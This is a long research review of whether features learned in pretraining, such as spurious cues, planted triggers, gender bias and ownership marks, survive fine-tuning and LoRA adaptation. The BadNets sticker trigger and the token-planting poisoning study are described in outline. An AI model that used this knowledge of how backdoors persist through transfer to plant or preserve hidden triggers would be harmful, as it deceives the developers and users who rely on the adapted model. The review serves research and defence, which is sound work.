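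Kumar and colleagues then measured how far full fine-tuning moves the features of a real ResNet-50. In one task, they trained the network to recognise bears from images of black bears and sloth bears, and tested it on brown bears and polar bears. Features of images like those in training moved by 0.0188 on average, and features of the unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts and well outside the measurement error (0.0001 for each), but it is small, since the features of the unfamiliar images moved 89% as far. Brown bears look much like black bears, so the response to a pattern less like the training images, such as a watermark, might move much less, but the experiment didn't test such patterns.

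Their concern is the opposite of Salman's, because they assume that the pretrained features are good and object that fine-tuning changes only some of them, which leaves the last layer fitted to a mixture. Across ten tests on unfamiliar data, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy, against 66.2% for training only the last layer. Full fine-tuning was better on familiar data (85.1% against 82.9%). Both concerns follow from the same fact about gradients, and whether it's good or bad that a feature stays in place depends on the feature.

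### Fine-tuning on clean data

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested whether fine-tuning on clean data removes a spurious feature from a deep network. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after adding a 3×3-pixel box to between 60% and 90% of the images. The position of the box indicated the class. They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 images without boxes.

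The table gives test accuracy in percent for networks from the 60% and 90% versions. In the "random box" test, the box is in a random position, so a network that ignores it should score as well as it does with no box. In the "random picture" test, the box stays but the picture comes from a random class, and the correct answer is the class that the box indicates. A network that ignores the box should score about 10% on this test.

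| Fine-tuning method | 60%: no box | 60%: random box | 60%: random picture | 90%: no box | 90%: random box | 90%: random picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 23.6 | 83.4 | 67.2 | 49.6 | 46.6 |
| All layers, small learning rate | 75.8 | 17.5 | 90.1 | 64.7 | 15.3 | 90.7 |
| Last layer only | 71.6 | 36.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 24.6 | 40.7 |
| Last layer, then all | 70.6 | 21.0 | 70.7 | 59.7 | 19.8 | 37.8 |
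| Connectivity-based | 74.1 | 73.4 | 8.8 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 13.1 |

Networks fine-tuned with any of the first four methods still rely strongly on the box. With all layers trainable at a medium learning rate, the network from the 60% version correctly classifies three quarters of clean images but less than a quarter of images with a misplaced box. A developer who tested only on clean images would miss this. Networks that never trained with boxes showed no such drop.

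Training more of the network doesn't consistently help. For the 60% version, retraining only the last layer leaves the network less reliant on the box than either way of retraining every layer. For the 90% version, training every layer at the medium rate does best of these four on the random-box test, and training every layer at the small rate does worst. So the learning rate can matter more than the number of trainable weights. We wouldn't expect this from the linear example, where a weight whose gradient is always zero stays the same at any learning rate.

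In longer runs on clean data, a large learning rate made the networks ignore the box. Lubana and colleagues warn that such a rate would probably also damage the useful pretrained features, defeating the purpose of pretraining. The networks also stopped relying on the box when every source image had a correct box. The source network had then learned nothing about the pictures, so it could not classify a clean image without changing how it worked.

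To find out whether fine-tuning had produced a really different network, they moved in a straight line from the source weights θ₁ to the fine-tuned weights θ₂,

θ(*t*) = (1 − *t*)θ₁ + *t*θ₂, with *t* going from 0 to 1,

and measured performance along the way. After fine-tuning at small or medium rates, performance on images with boxes generally stayed high along the whole line, and the networks at both ends responded to boxes in the same way. After fine-tuning at a large rate, performance dropped somewhere in the middle, and the two networks responded differently. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that a drop of this kind, if it remains after allowing for neurons that have merely swapped places, always means that two networks rely on different features.

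The last method in the table uses this idea. It adds two terms to the loss. One forces a drop on the line back to the source network, and the other makes average activations the same with and without the box. The method worked very well on CIFAR-10 but less well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. There, with cues in 90% of the source images, 46.0% of answers still followed the cue when the picture was random. That doesn't fit the paper's description of the networks as completely invariant to cues. The method also requires images with the unwanted feature, so the developer has to know what that feature is.

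The classes in these experiments are the same before and after fine-tuning, so the box still indicates a valid answer. This makes it easier for the feature to persist than in ordinary transfer, where the classes are new. The experiments are good evidence that clean data can leave a feature in use, but they don't show how often this happens when a network pretrained on ImageNet is fine-tuned on X-rays.

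### A feature can be covered without being deleted

A network that stops using a feature may still be able to compute it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) examined this in small transformers that count letters in strings. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples in pretraining were for counting *a*'s and 0.1% were for counting *b*'s. The researchers then fine-tuned the network to count *b*'s, on data where the number of *b*'s was often or always one more than the number of *a*'s. The network did well only on test strings where this relation held, apparently because it had learned to count the *a*'s and add one.

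The network kept its ability to count *a*'s. A linear classifier fitted to its internal activations could recover the number of *a*'s, and deleting 5 to 15 neurons made the network better at counting them and worse at its new task. Jain and colleagues call the small addition made by fine-tuning a "wrapper" around the old ability. As in the box experiments, the result depends on the learning rate. It is clearest at a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, these networks' activations contained less information about the number of *a*'s.

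They also retrained the networks on the old task to see how quickly the ability returned. This took between 100 and 1,000 steps if pretraining had included plenty of *b*'s. The network that had seen few *b*'s took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a comparison network that had started from counting *b*'s. That saving is modest. This case is the closest to a spurious feature because fine-tuning had built a shortcut on top of the old ability.

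A second experiment used language models that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues pretrained them on stories that included plot twists, fine-tuned them to avoid twists, and then trained them to write twists again. A control model had never seen twists in pretraining. The fairest comparison is with two fine-tuned models that wrote twists no more often than the control at the outset:

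| Retraining steps | Fine-tuned models | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% and 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% and 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% and 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% and 81% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models relearned twists faster, which suggests that the ability had survived. Almost all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only about 16 stories, and a single difference of 10 or 20 points is weak evidence. But the other fine-tuned models also relearned quickly, and a classifier fitted to the activations could still detect twists, so the ability does seem to have survived in these small models.

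If watermark detectors behave like this, one developer could fine-tune a network until watermarks no longer affect its predictions, and a second could bring that effect back by fine-tuning the network on data where watermarks happen to predict the label. This is only a possibility, because the experiments date from 2023 and don't involve images.

### Which weights each method can change

Developers choose mainly among four ways of adapting a network, which differ in how much they allow training to change:

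| Method | What training can change | Likely fate of a detector for a pattern absent from the target data |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | New weights on frozen activations | Stays intact; its effect depends on whether it also responds to useful content |
| Last layer, then all | Every weight, starting from a fitted last layer | Moves very little |
| Low-rank adapter | A small addition to frozen weight matrices | Stays in the frozen weights; the addition can cancel, strengthen or ignore it |
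| All layers | Every weight | Can change through weights it shares with other features, especially at high learning rates |

Salman and colleagues froze their networks' weights but kept updating the batch normalisation statistics, the means and variances used to rescale activations, so the networks were not completely frozen. These updates could even strengthen an inherited response. For example, if a detector's activations have a standard deviation of 1 on the source images but only 0.25 on target images that rarely trigger it, a watermark that used to produce a rescaled response of 2 would now produce one of 8.

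Training the last layer first and then the whole network avoids most of the feature movement that Kumar and colleagues object to. A random last layer makes large errors at first, and training on them changes the earlier layers too. A last layer that has already been trained makes smaller errors, and in their test the features moved roughly 20 times less than under ordinary full fine-tuning. This method also had the best average accuracy, 85.7% on familiar data and 68.9% on unfamiliar data. But less movement should also make a watermark detector more likely to survive. The box experiments neither confirm nor rule this out, since networks adapted this way sometimes relied on the box more than fully fine-tuned ones and sometimes less.

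### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular way to fine-tune large models cheaply. In the notation of *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), it freezes a pretrained weight matrix *W*₀ and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

*W* = *W*₀ + α̃*BA*.

The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and the number of rows in *A*, and α̃ is a scaling factor. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 16,000. *B* starts at zero and *A* at random values, so the adapted model is at first identical to the source model.

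An adapter's low rank doesn't itself prevent it from removing a watermark response, because cancelling the response to a single direction needs only a rank-one change. In the linear example, the adapter would have to add (0, 0, −2.0). But if the target images have no watermarks, training doesn't push it towards that solution.

Training an adapter can shift the watermark's weight slightly, whereas full fine-tuning would leave it at exactly 2.0. Suppose α̃ is 1 and *A* starts at (0.10, −0.20, 0.05). The third entry stays at 0.05, because its gradient is multiplied by the watermark feature, which is always zero. Meanwhile *B* changes to fit the target task, say from 0 to 0.6, so the watermark's total weight becomes 2.0 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 2.03. A different random start might have given 1.97. Weight decay doesn't remove the watermark's weight either, because it shrinks the adapter and so pulls the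 model back towards the source weights, not towards zero.

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) points out that in deep networks the adapter's effect on activations also depends on the input. Changes in one layer also affect all later layers. The linear example therefore can't show how much of a source model's behaviour LoRA preserves. Most of the measurements come from language models.

Studies generally find that LoRA preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), language models trained further on 20 billion tokens of code had a retention score of 0.617 with LoRA at rank 256 and 0.545 with full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, the scores were almost equal (0.616 and 0.613). *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reviews similar evidence that LoRA models stay closer to their pretrained knowledge, while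 fully fine-tuned ones fit the new data more closely. Still, *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA substantially lowered performance in the source domain, so freezing the original weights doesn't preserve the original behaviour.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) suggests one reason for the difference. It compared the directions that each weight matrix amplifies most before and after fine-tuning. LoRA introduced strong new directions unlike any in the pretrained matrix, while full fine-tuning did not. The new directions were absent in a LoRA model with a very high rank of 2,048. These results are consistent with LoRA adding new mechanisms on top of the pretrained ones, although the comparison didn't follow any particular feature.

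*Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (Das, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence on inherited behaviour. The researchers collected toxic and stereotyped completions from two of Meta's language models, Llama-2 7B and OPT 1.3B, and fine-tuned the models on harmless alternatives. Full fine-tuning removed most of the harmful completions. LoRA mostly left them in place at the lowest ranks and came closer to full fine-tuning at higher ranks. The target data in this experiment directly contradicted the old behaviour. If a watermark never appears in the target data, even full fine-tuning may not correct the model's learned response to it.

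Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, found a less consistent pattern. They compared performance across groups such as genders and races in two vision models and two language models. LoRA widened the differences between groups in some cases, but in many others it was as fair as full fine-tuning or fairer. This result is compatible with that of Das and colleagues because the two studies measure different things, and unequal accuracy can come from the target data as easily as from pretraining. Together, the studies don't support a general claim that LoRA makes a model more biased.

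More recent work on LoRA and spurious features mostly concerns shortcuts in the target data. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) inserted a word or other token into fine-tuning texts of one class, and the adapted language model came to rely on it. The project page gives an example that uses a single date. The base model assigned 14,003 of 25,000 texts to the first of two classes. That number rose to 24,686 when the date was inserted into fine-tuning texts of the first class, and fell to 512 when it was inserted into those of the second.

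In a thesis, Mateos Salles extends the work to image models and finds that a higher rank increases reliance on a weak planted signal but reduces reliance on a strong one. *FiLoRA* (2026) removed spurious cues from the input and found unstable predictions with LoRA, full fine-tuning and prompting alike. All of this is good evidence that LoRA doesn't protect a model against new shortcuts, but it doesn't show whether LoRA preserves old ones, because none of these comparisons plants a feature in the source data and then follows it through both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

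Methods for removing new shortcuts may also miss inherited ones. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats a LoRA update as roughly the sum of one gradient per training example, and assumes that each gradient splits into a task part and a shortcut part. A watermark that appears in no target example contributes nothing to that sum, so a search of the update would miss it even if the frozen weights respond to it strongly. *BA-LoRA* (2024) calls the problem of biases inherited from pretraining "catastrophic inheritance" and describes methods for reducing it within LoRA as underexplored.

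Anyone comparing inherited features under LoRA and full fine-tuning would also have to choose the learning rates carefully. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a classifier of unsafe prompts 15 times with each method. After the researchers used separate data to choose a better learning rate for each method, LoRA rose 1.88 points to 84.45% and full fine-tuning fell 0.56 points to 84.07%. These scores were close enough to count as equivalent, whereas the earlier comparison had been inconclusive. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) found that stronger pretraining can slow LoRA's adaptation, and that source models trained for longer sometimes ended up worse on the target task. A LoRA model that still responds to a watermark may therefore just have adapted too slowly to lose the response, in which case a higher learning rate might remove it without an increase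 in rank.

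## Do planted and natural features survive in controlled experiments?

Planted features allow the strongest comparison, against a source model that never saw the pattern. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early experiment of this kind from security research, studied an attacker who publishes a pretrained network that behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in the image.

### A sticker on traffic signs

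Researchers trained a network to find US traffic signs and sort them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. On some training images, they pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign and replaced the label with a random wrong one. The trained network correctly classified 86.4% of plain signs but only 1.3% of signs with the square.

They then adapted the network to Swedish signs, which come in five categories. They kept the convolutional layers, which turn the image into features, and trained the three layers above them from scratch on Swedish signs without squares. For comparison, they did the same with a US network that had never seen the square. On plain signs, the network from the planted source was slightly more accurate than the other one (74.9% against 72.7%). The table gives the percentage points of accuracy that the square cost each of them:

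| Swedish signs | Loss, clean source | Loss, planted source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | −2.4 (a gain) | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Mandatory | 4.8 | 22.3 | 17.5 |
| Prohibitory | 4.3 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Warning | 17.3 | 22.6 | 5.3 |
| Other | 2.4 | 17.2 | 14.8 |
| Average | 2.5 | 13.3 | 10.8 |

With the square added, the network from the planted source lost 13.3 points on average and the network from the clean source lost 2.5, so about 11 points of the drop come from the planted feature. The comparison matters most for warning signs, where the network from the planted source lost 22.6 points but the one from the clean source lost 17.3, so most of the damage on those signs probably comes from covering part of the picture.

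Transfer also greatly weakened the effect. The square lowered accuracy by 85 points on US signs and 13 on Swedish ones. This is probably because the new layers were trained without the square, so they never learned to give wrong answers when it appears. The square can only disturb features that those layers use for other purposes.

The abstract of *BadNets* reports a larger drop, of 25%. Gu and colleagues got this figure by finding the neurons that detect the square and multiplying their input weights by 20 before transfer. Accuracy on signs with the square then fell to 45.1%, which is 25 points below the clean-source network's 70.2% on such signs. An attacker can amplify a feature this way, but a feature that a network learns by accident isn't amplified, so the 11-point drop is a better guide to accidental features.

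### A yellow square on dogs

Even the unamplified version of that experiment used deliberately wrong labels. In 2022, Salman and colleagues planted a feature that looks more like a natural spurious correlation. They added a yellow square to a share of ImageNet's dog images, for example 10%, and left the labels unchanged, so the square predicts that an image shows one of ImageNet's 118 kinds of dog.

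They pretrained one ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on these images and another on unmodified ImageNet. They then adapted both to various target datasets that contained no squares and compared the ASRs over five random trials. Target datasets across the paper range from 2,040 training images of flowers to 75,750 of food. The paper shows the ASRs in bar charts without giving the values, so it is better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size.

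With frozen features, the planted square persisted consistently. Across target datasets, the network from the planted source had a higher ASR than the one from the clean source.

With full-network fine-tuning, the difference was smaller but still appeared across the target datasets. Salman and colleagues used the same training settings, including the learning rate, for both methods. In the box experiments by Lubana and colleagues, the learning rate strongly affected whether a cue survived. A different rate might therefore have widened or closed the gap between the two methods here.

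Salman and colleagues then varied how many source images contained the square. In the source model, the attack success rate rose as more images contained it. After transfer, the square still had an effect when only a small share of the source images had contained it, but the size of the effect was not clearly related to that share.

They conclude that the strength of the correlation in the source data does not affect how sensitive the adapted model is. But they varied how common the square was, not how strongly it correlated with "dog". In every version, every square was on a dog, so it predicted "dog" perfectly. To vary the strength of the correlation, they would have had to put some squares on other things, such as cats or cars.

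A possible explanation is that the network needs relatively few examples to form a detector for the square, and that further examples mainly increase the weight it gets in the last layer, which transfer discards. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so its 118 dog classes contain about 150,000. Even 1% of those would be 1,500 images, which is probably enough to learn to detect something as simple as a yellow square. This explanation is a guess, because the paper did not measure the detectors directly. Either way, a pattern that is rare in the source data can still affect the adapted model.

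**De-biased target data.** In another version, the researchers added the square to target images at random and evenly across classes, so that it did not predict the class. This removed the inherited sensitivity when every layer could change, but only part of it when the features were frozen. One possible explanation is that a frozen feature may mix the square with useful information, like the activation in the previous section that mixes an object with a watermark. The remedy also requires knowing what the pattern is, so that it can be added to the target images.

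An appendix repeats the basic experiment with several other standard architectures, using CIFAR-10 as the target dataset. With frozen features, the square persisted in all of them. With full-network fine-tuning, every architecture except ResNet-18 seemed more robust.

This considerably weakens the case for persistence under full fine-tuning, because the main paper's evidence comes entirely from ResNet-18, the most susceptible network in the comparison. However, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, far more than most of the other target datasets, and a longer training run has more chance to change a detector. The other architectures might be less robust on a small target dataset, but Salman and colleagues did not test this.

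### People with dogs, gender with age

Natural features often overlap with useful ones, unlike a yellow square, which is unrelated to the rest of the picture. Salman and colleagues first tested natural features by training ResNet-18 networks to tell dogs from cats in COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. In one source dataset, people appeared with dogs but never with cats, and the other contained no people. They fine-tuned both networks on 485 images of dogs and 485 of cats, all without people, and then tested them on images with and without people.

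The network from the biased source remained highly sensitive to people, whether or not its features were frozen. The target task had the same two classes as the source task, so treating people as a sign of a dog still led to a valid label. Fine-tuning also lasted only about 100 steps. Both conditions make persistence more likely than it would be for an ImageNet network adapted to X-rays.

The comparison network also responded slightly to people, although it had never been shown any. Salman and colleagues suspect that photographs with people differ in other ways, such as which objects they contain. The inherited effect is therefore the difference between the two networks' responses, which is smaller than the biased network's full response.

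For the second test they used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and trained networks to tell old faces from young ones. The numbers of images were:

| Dataset | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, correlated | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Source, balanced | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Target, women only | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Target, 80% women | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
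| Target, 50% women | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

A network that judged age by gender alone would be right on 80% of the correlated source images but only 50% of the images in each target dataset. In the women-only dataset, gender never varies, so training is unlikely to correct the network's response to it. In the other two, men are equally likely to be old or young, so relying on gender causes errors that training can correct.

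The association still persisted. After adaptation to each of the three target datasets, the networks pretrained on the correlated source were more sensitive to gender than those pretrained on the balanced source, both with frozen features and with full fine-tuning. For one of these results, a caption in the paper's main text describes the target dataset as half men and half women, while the appendix identifies it as the one with 80% women. This discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because the appendix reports the same direction of effect for both datasets.

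The raw accuracy gap between men and women is harder to interpret. As the share of men in the target dataset changed, the networks sometimes became more sensitive to the presence of men and sometimes to the presence of women. The gap in a single adapted model therefore reflects both what the network inherited and the make-up of the target data, and only comparison with the balanced source can separate them.

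These results differ from those for the yellow square, whose effect disappeared after full fine-tuning on de-biased target data. The effect of gender may be harder to remove because gender overlaps with cues to age, such as hair. The runs were also short, at about 200 steps (10,000 images, batches of 1,024 and 20 passes through the data), and more steps might have reduced the effect further. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Wang and Russakovsky argue that fine-tuning data can overwrite an inherited bias.

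### Fences, tennis balls and hats

In the COCO and CelebA experiments, Salman and colleagues strengthened the correlation in the source data. In their last experiments, they used an ordinary ImageNet network and looked for patterns that it already associated with a class. They chose a chain-link pattern, a yellow circle and a hat, which are easy to lay over any image. When they added each pattern to all the ImageNet images, the network's predictions shifted towards "chainlink fence", "tennis ball" and "cowboy hat" respectively.

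They then adapted the network to datasets without these classes and laid the patterns over the test images. They tested the fence on CIFAR-10 and on datasets of birds, flowers, food and scenes. They tested the circle on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, aircraft, birds and scenes, and the hat on CIFAR-10 only. In each case the adapted networks' predictions became highly skewed, while networks trained from scratch on the target data spread their predictions almost evenly over the classes. On CIFAR-10, the fence and the circle skewed predictions both with frozen features and with full fine-tuning.

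These patterns are not spurious in ImageNet, though. A chain-link pattern defines the class "chainlink fence", and a yellow circle makes up much of a tennis ball's appearance. They become irrelevant only in the target task, where a fence in front of a bird doesn't change its species. The experiment is therefore evidence that adapted networks inherit responses to source features in general. A detector for Chinese watermarks might well persist too, but Salman and colleagues did not test whether one survives transfer.

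### What the measurements miss

A pattern that completely controls a classifier's answers can still have an ASR below 100%. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 test images, 90 from each of ten classes, and a pattern then makes it answer "dog" every time. It gets 810 images wrong, but the 90 dogs still count as correct, so the ASR is only 90%. With two equally common classes the ASR would be 50%, and with the 500 kinds of bird in one of the target datasets it would be 99.8%. Comparing two networks on the same target dataset is therefore safer than comparing ASRs across datasets.

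The ASR also excludes changes that don't turn a right answer into a wrong one. For example, it stays the same when a pattern lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.55 in a two-class task, or changes one wrong answer to another.

The ASR is also hard to compare between networks of different accuracy, because it counts only images that the network classifies correctly without the pattern. A more accurate network gets more of the difficult images right, and small disturbances probably change those answers more easily, so its ASR could be higher than a weaker network's even if both respond equally to the pattern. This is a good reason to compare networks pretrained on planted and clean ImageNet, which should be about equally accurate, instead of comparing a pretrained network with one trained from scratch.

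The experiments with fences, balls and hats show that something about pretraining makes the adapted network respond strongly to the overlay, but they don't show that the response comes from the ImageNet class in question. An unfamiliar pattern across the whole image might push a pretrained network towards one class for some other reason. It would help to test an overlay with similar contrast and coverage that doesn't belong to any ImageNet class, and to repeat the experiment with a source model pretrained without fence images.

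An even distribution of predictions also doesn't prove that the networks trained from scratch were unaffected. Suppose an overlay makes a network misclassify half the images in each of ten classes, and the errors fall evenly on the other nine. The network still predicts each class 10% of the time, although its accuracy has fallen from 100% to 50%. The even distributions rule out a strong pull towards one class, but ruling out other damage would require comparing accuracy with and without the overlay.

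Neither measure is evidence of harm in deployment, because the experimenters put the pattern on every test image.

### Evidence from newer models

The results for frozen features are the most likely to generalise. They hold across all the architectures Salman and colleagues tested, and the traffic-sign experiment gave the same result with a different network five years earlier. The results for full fine-tuning come mainly from ResNet-18, and larger models with broader pretraining may behave differently.

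Few researchers seem to have repeated the design on newer vision models. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a review, describes bias transfer as studied mostly in language models, with Salman and colleagues as the exception in computer vision. The review omits Wang and Russakovsky, but even two studies are a small literature. In 2025, researchers working on newer architectures studied related questions instead.

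*Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) measured position bias, or how much vision transformers rely on where something appears in an image. It compared transformers trained from scratch on several datasets with others fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The paper infers that ImageNet pretraining teaches some position bias and that fine-tuned models inherit it, but the fine-tuned models had slightly less of it than those trained from scratch. Unlike the yellow square, position bias can also come from the target data, because a network trained from scratch will learn to expect objects in a certain place if they usually appear there.

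*From Global to Local* (2025) examined whether CLIP's performance gaps between men and women, and between people with lighter and darker skin, persist after adaptation. Before adaptation, it measured how often the right match was among the model's top five results. Afterwards, it measured the accuracy of answers to questions about images, or the quality of captions. The gaps before adaptation did not consistently predict the gaps afterwards, either in the same direction or in reverse.

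That result doesn't contradict the experiments with planted features, because a model can do worse on one group without relying on a spurious feature. The group's pictures may be darker, for example, or its captions harder to match, and neither problem will necessarily appear in the next task. But the study does suggest that a developer can't predict an adapted model's group differences just by measuring the source model's.

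### Ownership marks

Research on ownership marks provides a second body of evidence, since developers who sell or share a network want its mark to survive fine-tuning. Some papers report that marks survive transfer, while another reports that transfer removes them. Most of this apparent conflict comes from differences in how the papers define transfer and check for the mark.

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, trained networks to give randomly chosen labels to a set of abstract images known only to the owner. They then fine-tuned all the layers on a different dataset, with a new output layer for its classes. To test whether the network still gave the secret labels, they put the original output layer back. It gave most of them after transfer between similar collections of everyday photographs, and about a quarter after transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10,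 which is far above chance with 1,000 possible labels.

This is good evidence that traces of the mark remained in the layers below the output. But because the check used the old output layer, it doesn't show that the mark affected the network's predictions on the new task. Adi and colleagues also fine-tuned at the lowest learning rate from the original training, and low rates generally help old features survive.

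Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, used a different kind of mark and moved a network from German traffic signs to US ones. The new network no longer had the German label that the mark relied on, so before testing for the mark they restored the original labels and briefly retrained the network on German signs. The mark returned almost completely, even in networks where every layer had changed. The retraining images didn't contain the mark, so the information must have survived in the weights. Like the relearning experiments on small language models, this shows that a short period of training can bring back an old behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour was active in the meantime.

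Even as evidence of presence, these results may not apply to accidental features. The designers trained the planted marks specifically to be hard to remove, and nobody did this for the watermark detector a network learns from ImageNet. That detector might, however, share more of its weights than the planted marks do with features the new task needs, which could protect it.

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, tested eleven marking methods and reported that transfer learning removed all the marks on CIFAR-10 and almost all on ImageNet. However, they started with a different pretrained network and trained it on labels predicted by the marked network, so a mark could reach the second network only through those labels. Their experiment tested whether a network trained to copy a marked network's behaviour inherits its mark, but did not test what happens when a developer fine-tunes the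 marked network itself.

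## When does the fine-tuning data overwrite an inherited feature?

In most of the planted-feature experiments, the target images lacked the feature, so fine-tuning provided little signal to correct the model's reliance on it. In practice, the feature may well appear in the target data too, and may even correlate with the new label. Wang and Russakovsky (2023) studied this case with gender as the feature. They found that a biased source model sometimes makes the adapted model more biased, but fairly small changes to the target dataset can correct much of the problem.

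They first trained a ResNet-50 from scratch to tell men from women in CelebA portraits, which gave them a source model with a strong response to gender. As controls, they trained three more networks to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 portraits to recognise one of eleven other attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes. They measured bias as the gap in false positive rates between women and men.

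For four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags), the network that had started as a gender classifier had a larger gap than any of the controls.

The count of four attributes out of eleven is weak evidence on its own. If the choice of source model made no difference, the gender-trained network would still have the largest gap of the four networks on about a quarter of the attributes, or two or three of them. Wang and Russakovsky's analysis of when the effect occurs is better evidence.

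### Correlation, salience and the number of target images

They identified three conditions that make an inherited bias more likely to matter. One is the correlation level, which measures how closely the attribute goes with gender in the target data:

correlation level = (women with the attribute) / (everyone with the attribute).

When 80% of the people with the attribute are women, a network can reduce its errors during fine-tuning by relying on gender.

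Another condition is salience, or how easy gender is to learn compared with the attribute. To measure it for eyebags, a researcher trains a network on equal numbers of women with eyebags and men without them. Either cue gives the right answer, so the network can learn whichever is easier. The researcher then tests it on all four combinations of gender and eyebags in equal numbers. If the network's score separates women from men with an AUC of 0.9 but separates eyebags from no eyebags with an AUC of 0.6, the difference of 0.3 means gender is more salient. A second test pairs eyebags with men instead.

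Wang and Russakovsky estimated the effects of these two conditions from 22 observations, testing each of the eleven attributes at its natural correlation level and again at 80%. The coefficient was 2.19 for correlation level (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 3.85) and 1.30 for salience (0.27 to 2.34). A biased source model therefore matters more when gender predicts the attribute well and when the attribute is harder to see than gender. There is reasonable evidence that both effects are positive, but their sizes are very uncertain, since the upper end of each interval is at least seven times the lower end. The two coefficients can't be compared directly, because the conditions are measured on different scales.

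The third condition is the number of target images, which ranged from 16 to the full set of about 130,000. For earrings, the gender-trained network and the control reached about the same gap at around 512 images. For eyebags, which are less salient and more strongly correlated with gender, this took around 4,096 images. With few images, a network trained from scratch had a smaller gap than either, but it was also much less accurate.

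The result for earrings partly conflicts with the earlier one, because earrings were among the four affected attributes at 1,024 images, past the point where the networks converged. The effect on earrings was the smallest of the four, and the control network was chosen differently in the two analyses, so the effect may have been too small to measure reliably.

More target images help only if training on them discourages use of the inherited feature. In a supplementary experiment, Wang and Russakovsky sorted COCO photographs by how easily the objects in them revealed the gender of the people, and fine-tuned networks on the half where this was easiest. When they increased the number of images from 1,000 to 10,000, the difference between the gender-trained source and the control grew. They suggest that the correlation was so strong that the network benefited from continuing to use it. When they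 blurred the objects instead, more images shrank the difference.

*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) also reports an effect of pretraining that does not fade with more target data. The researchers pretrained one disease classifier on synthetic images with equal numbers from each demographic group, and another on synthetic images that matched the unequal proportions in the real data. They then fine-tuned both on between 1% and 100% of the real training images. The classifier with balanced pretraining performed better at every amount of real data.

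This is only partly a counterexample. The researchers fine-tuned at a tenth of the pretraining learning rate, which makes persistence more likely. They also measured the classifiers' overall and worst-group performance, not their reliance on a particular feature. The classifier with matched pretraining did worse than one trained on real images alone, although both learned from the same group proportions, so something other than inherited demographic bias must explain at least part of that shortfall.

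### Correcting the gap through the target data

Salience is hard to change, but developers can change the correlation level by choosing different target images. Wang and Russakovsky tested this with several widely used source models, including MoCo, which learns by matching altered versions of the same image. For eyebags, they set the correlation level of the test set to 20%, so that 80% of the people with eyebags were men. They kept the test set fixed while varying the level in the fine-tuning data, first by collecting different images and then by giving the existing images different weights. The results for MoCo were:

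| Correlation level in fine-tuning data | AUC, new images | Gap, new images | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

A gap of −0.46 means that the model wrongly predicts eyebags for men 46 percentage points more often than for women. Raising the share of women among people with eyebags in the fine-tuning data from 20% to 30% cuts this gap by about 40% without lowering the AUC. Raising it to 40% nearly closes the gap but lowers the AUC by 0.03. Some drop is to be expected because gender still predicts eyebags in the test set, so ignoring it discards useful information.

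Reweighting needs no new images. To reach 30%, each woman with eyebags has to count about 1.7 times as much as each man with eyebags, because

(0.3 / 0.7) ÷ (0.2 / 0.8) ≈ 1.71.

For 40%, the factor is about 2.7. Reweighting reduced the gap less than new images did, perhaps because it repeats the same few women instead of showing the network a greater variety. With only 128 fine-tuning images, the correlation level had to change more.

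These results show that a developer can reduce the total gap, which matters most for the finished model, through the target data. They don't show how much of the original gap was inherited, because the fine-tuning data at the 20% level train the network to associate eyebags with men, whatever source model it started from.

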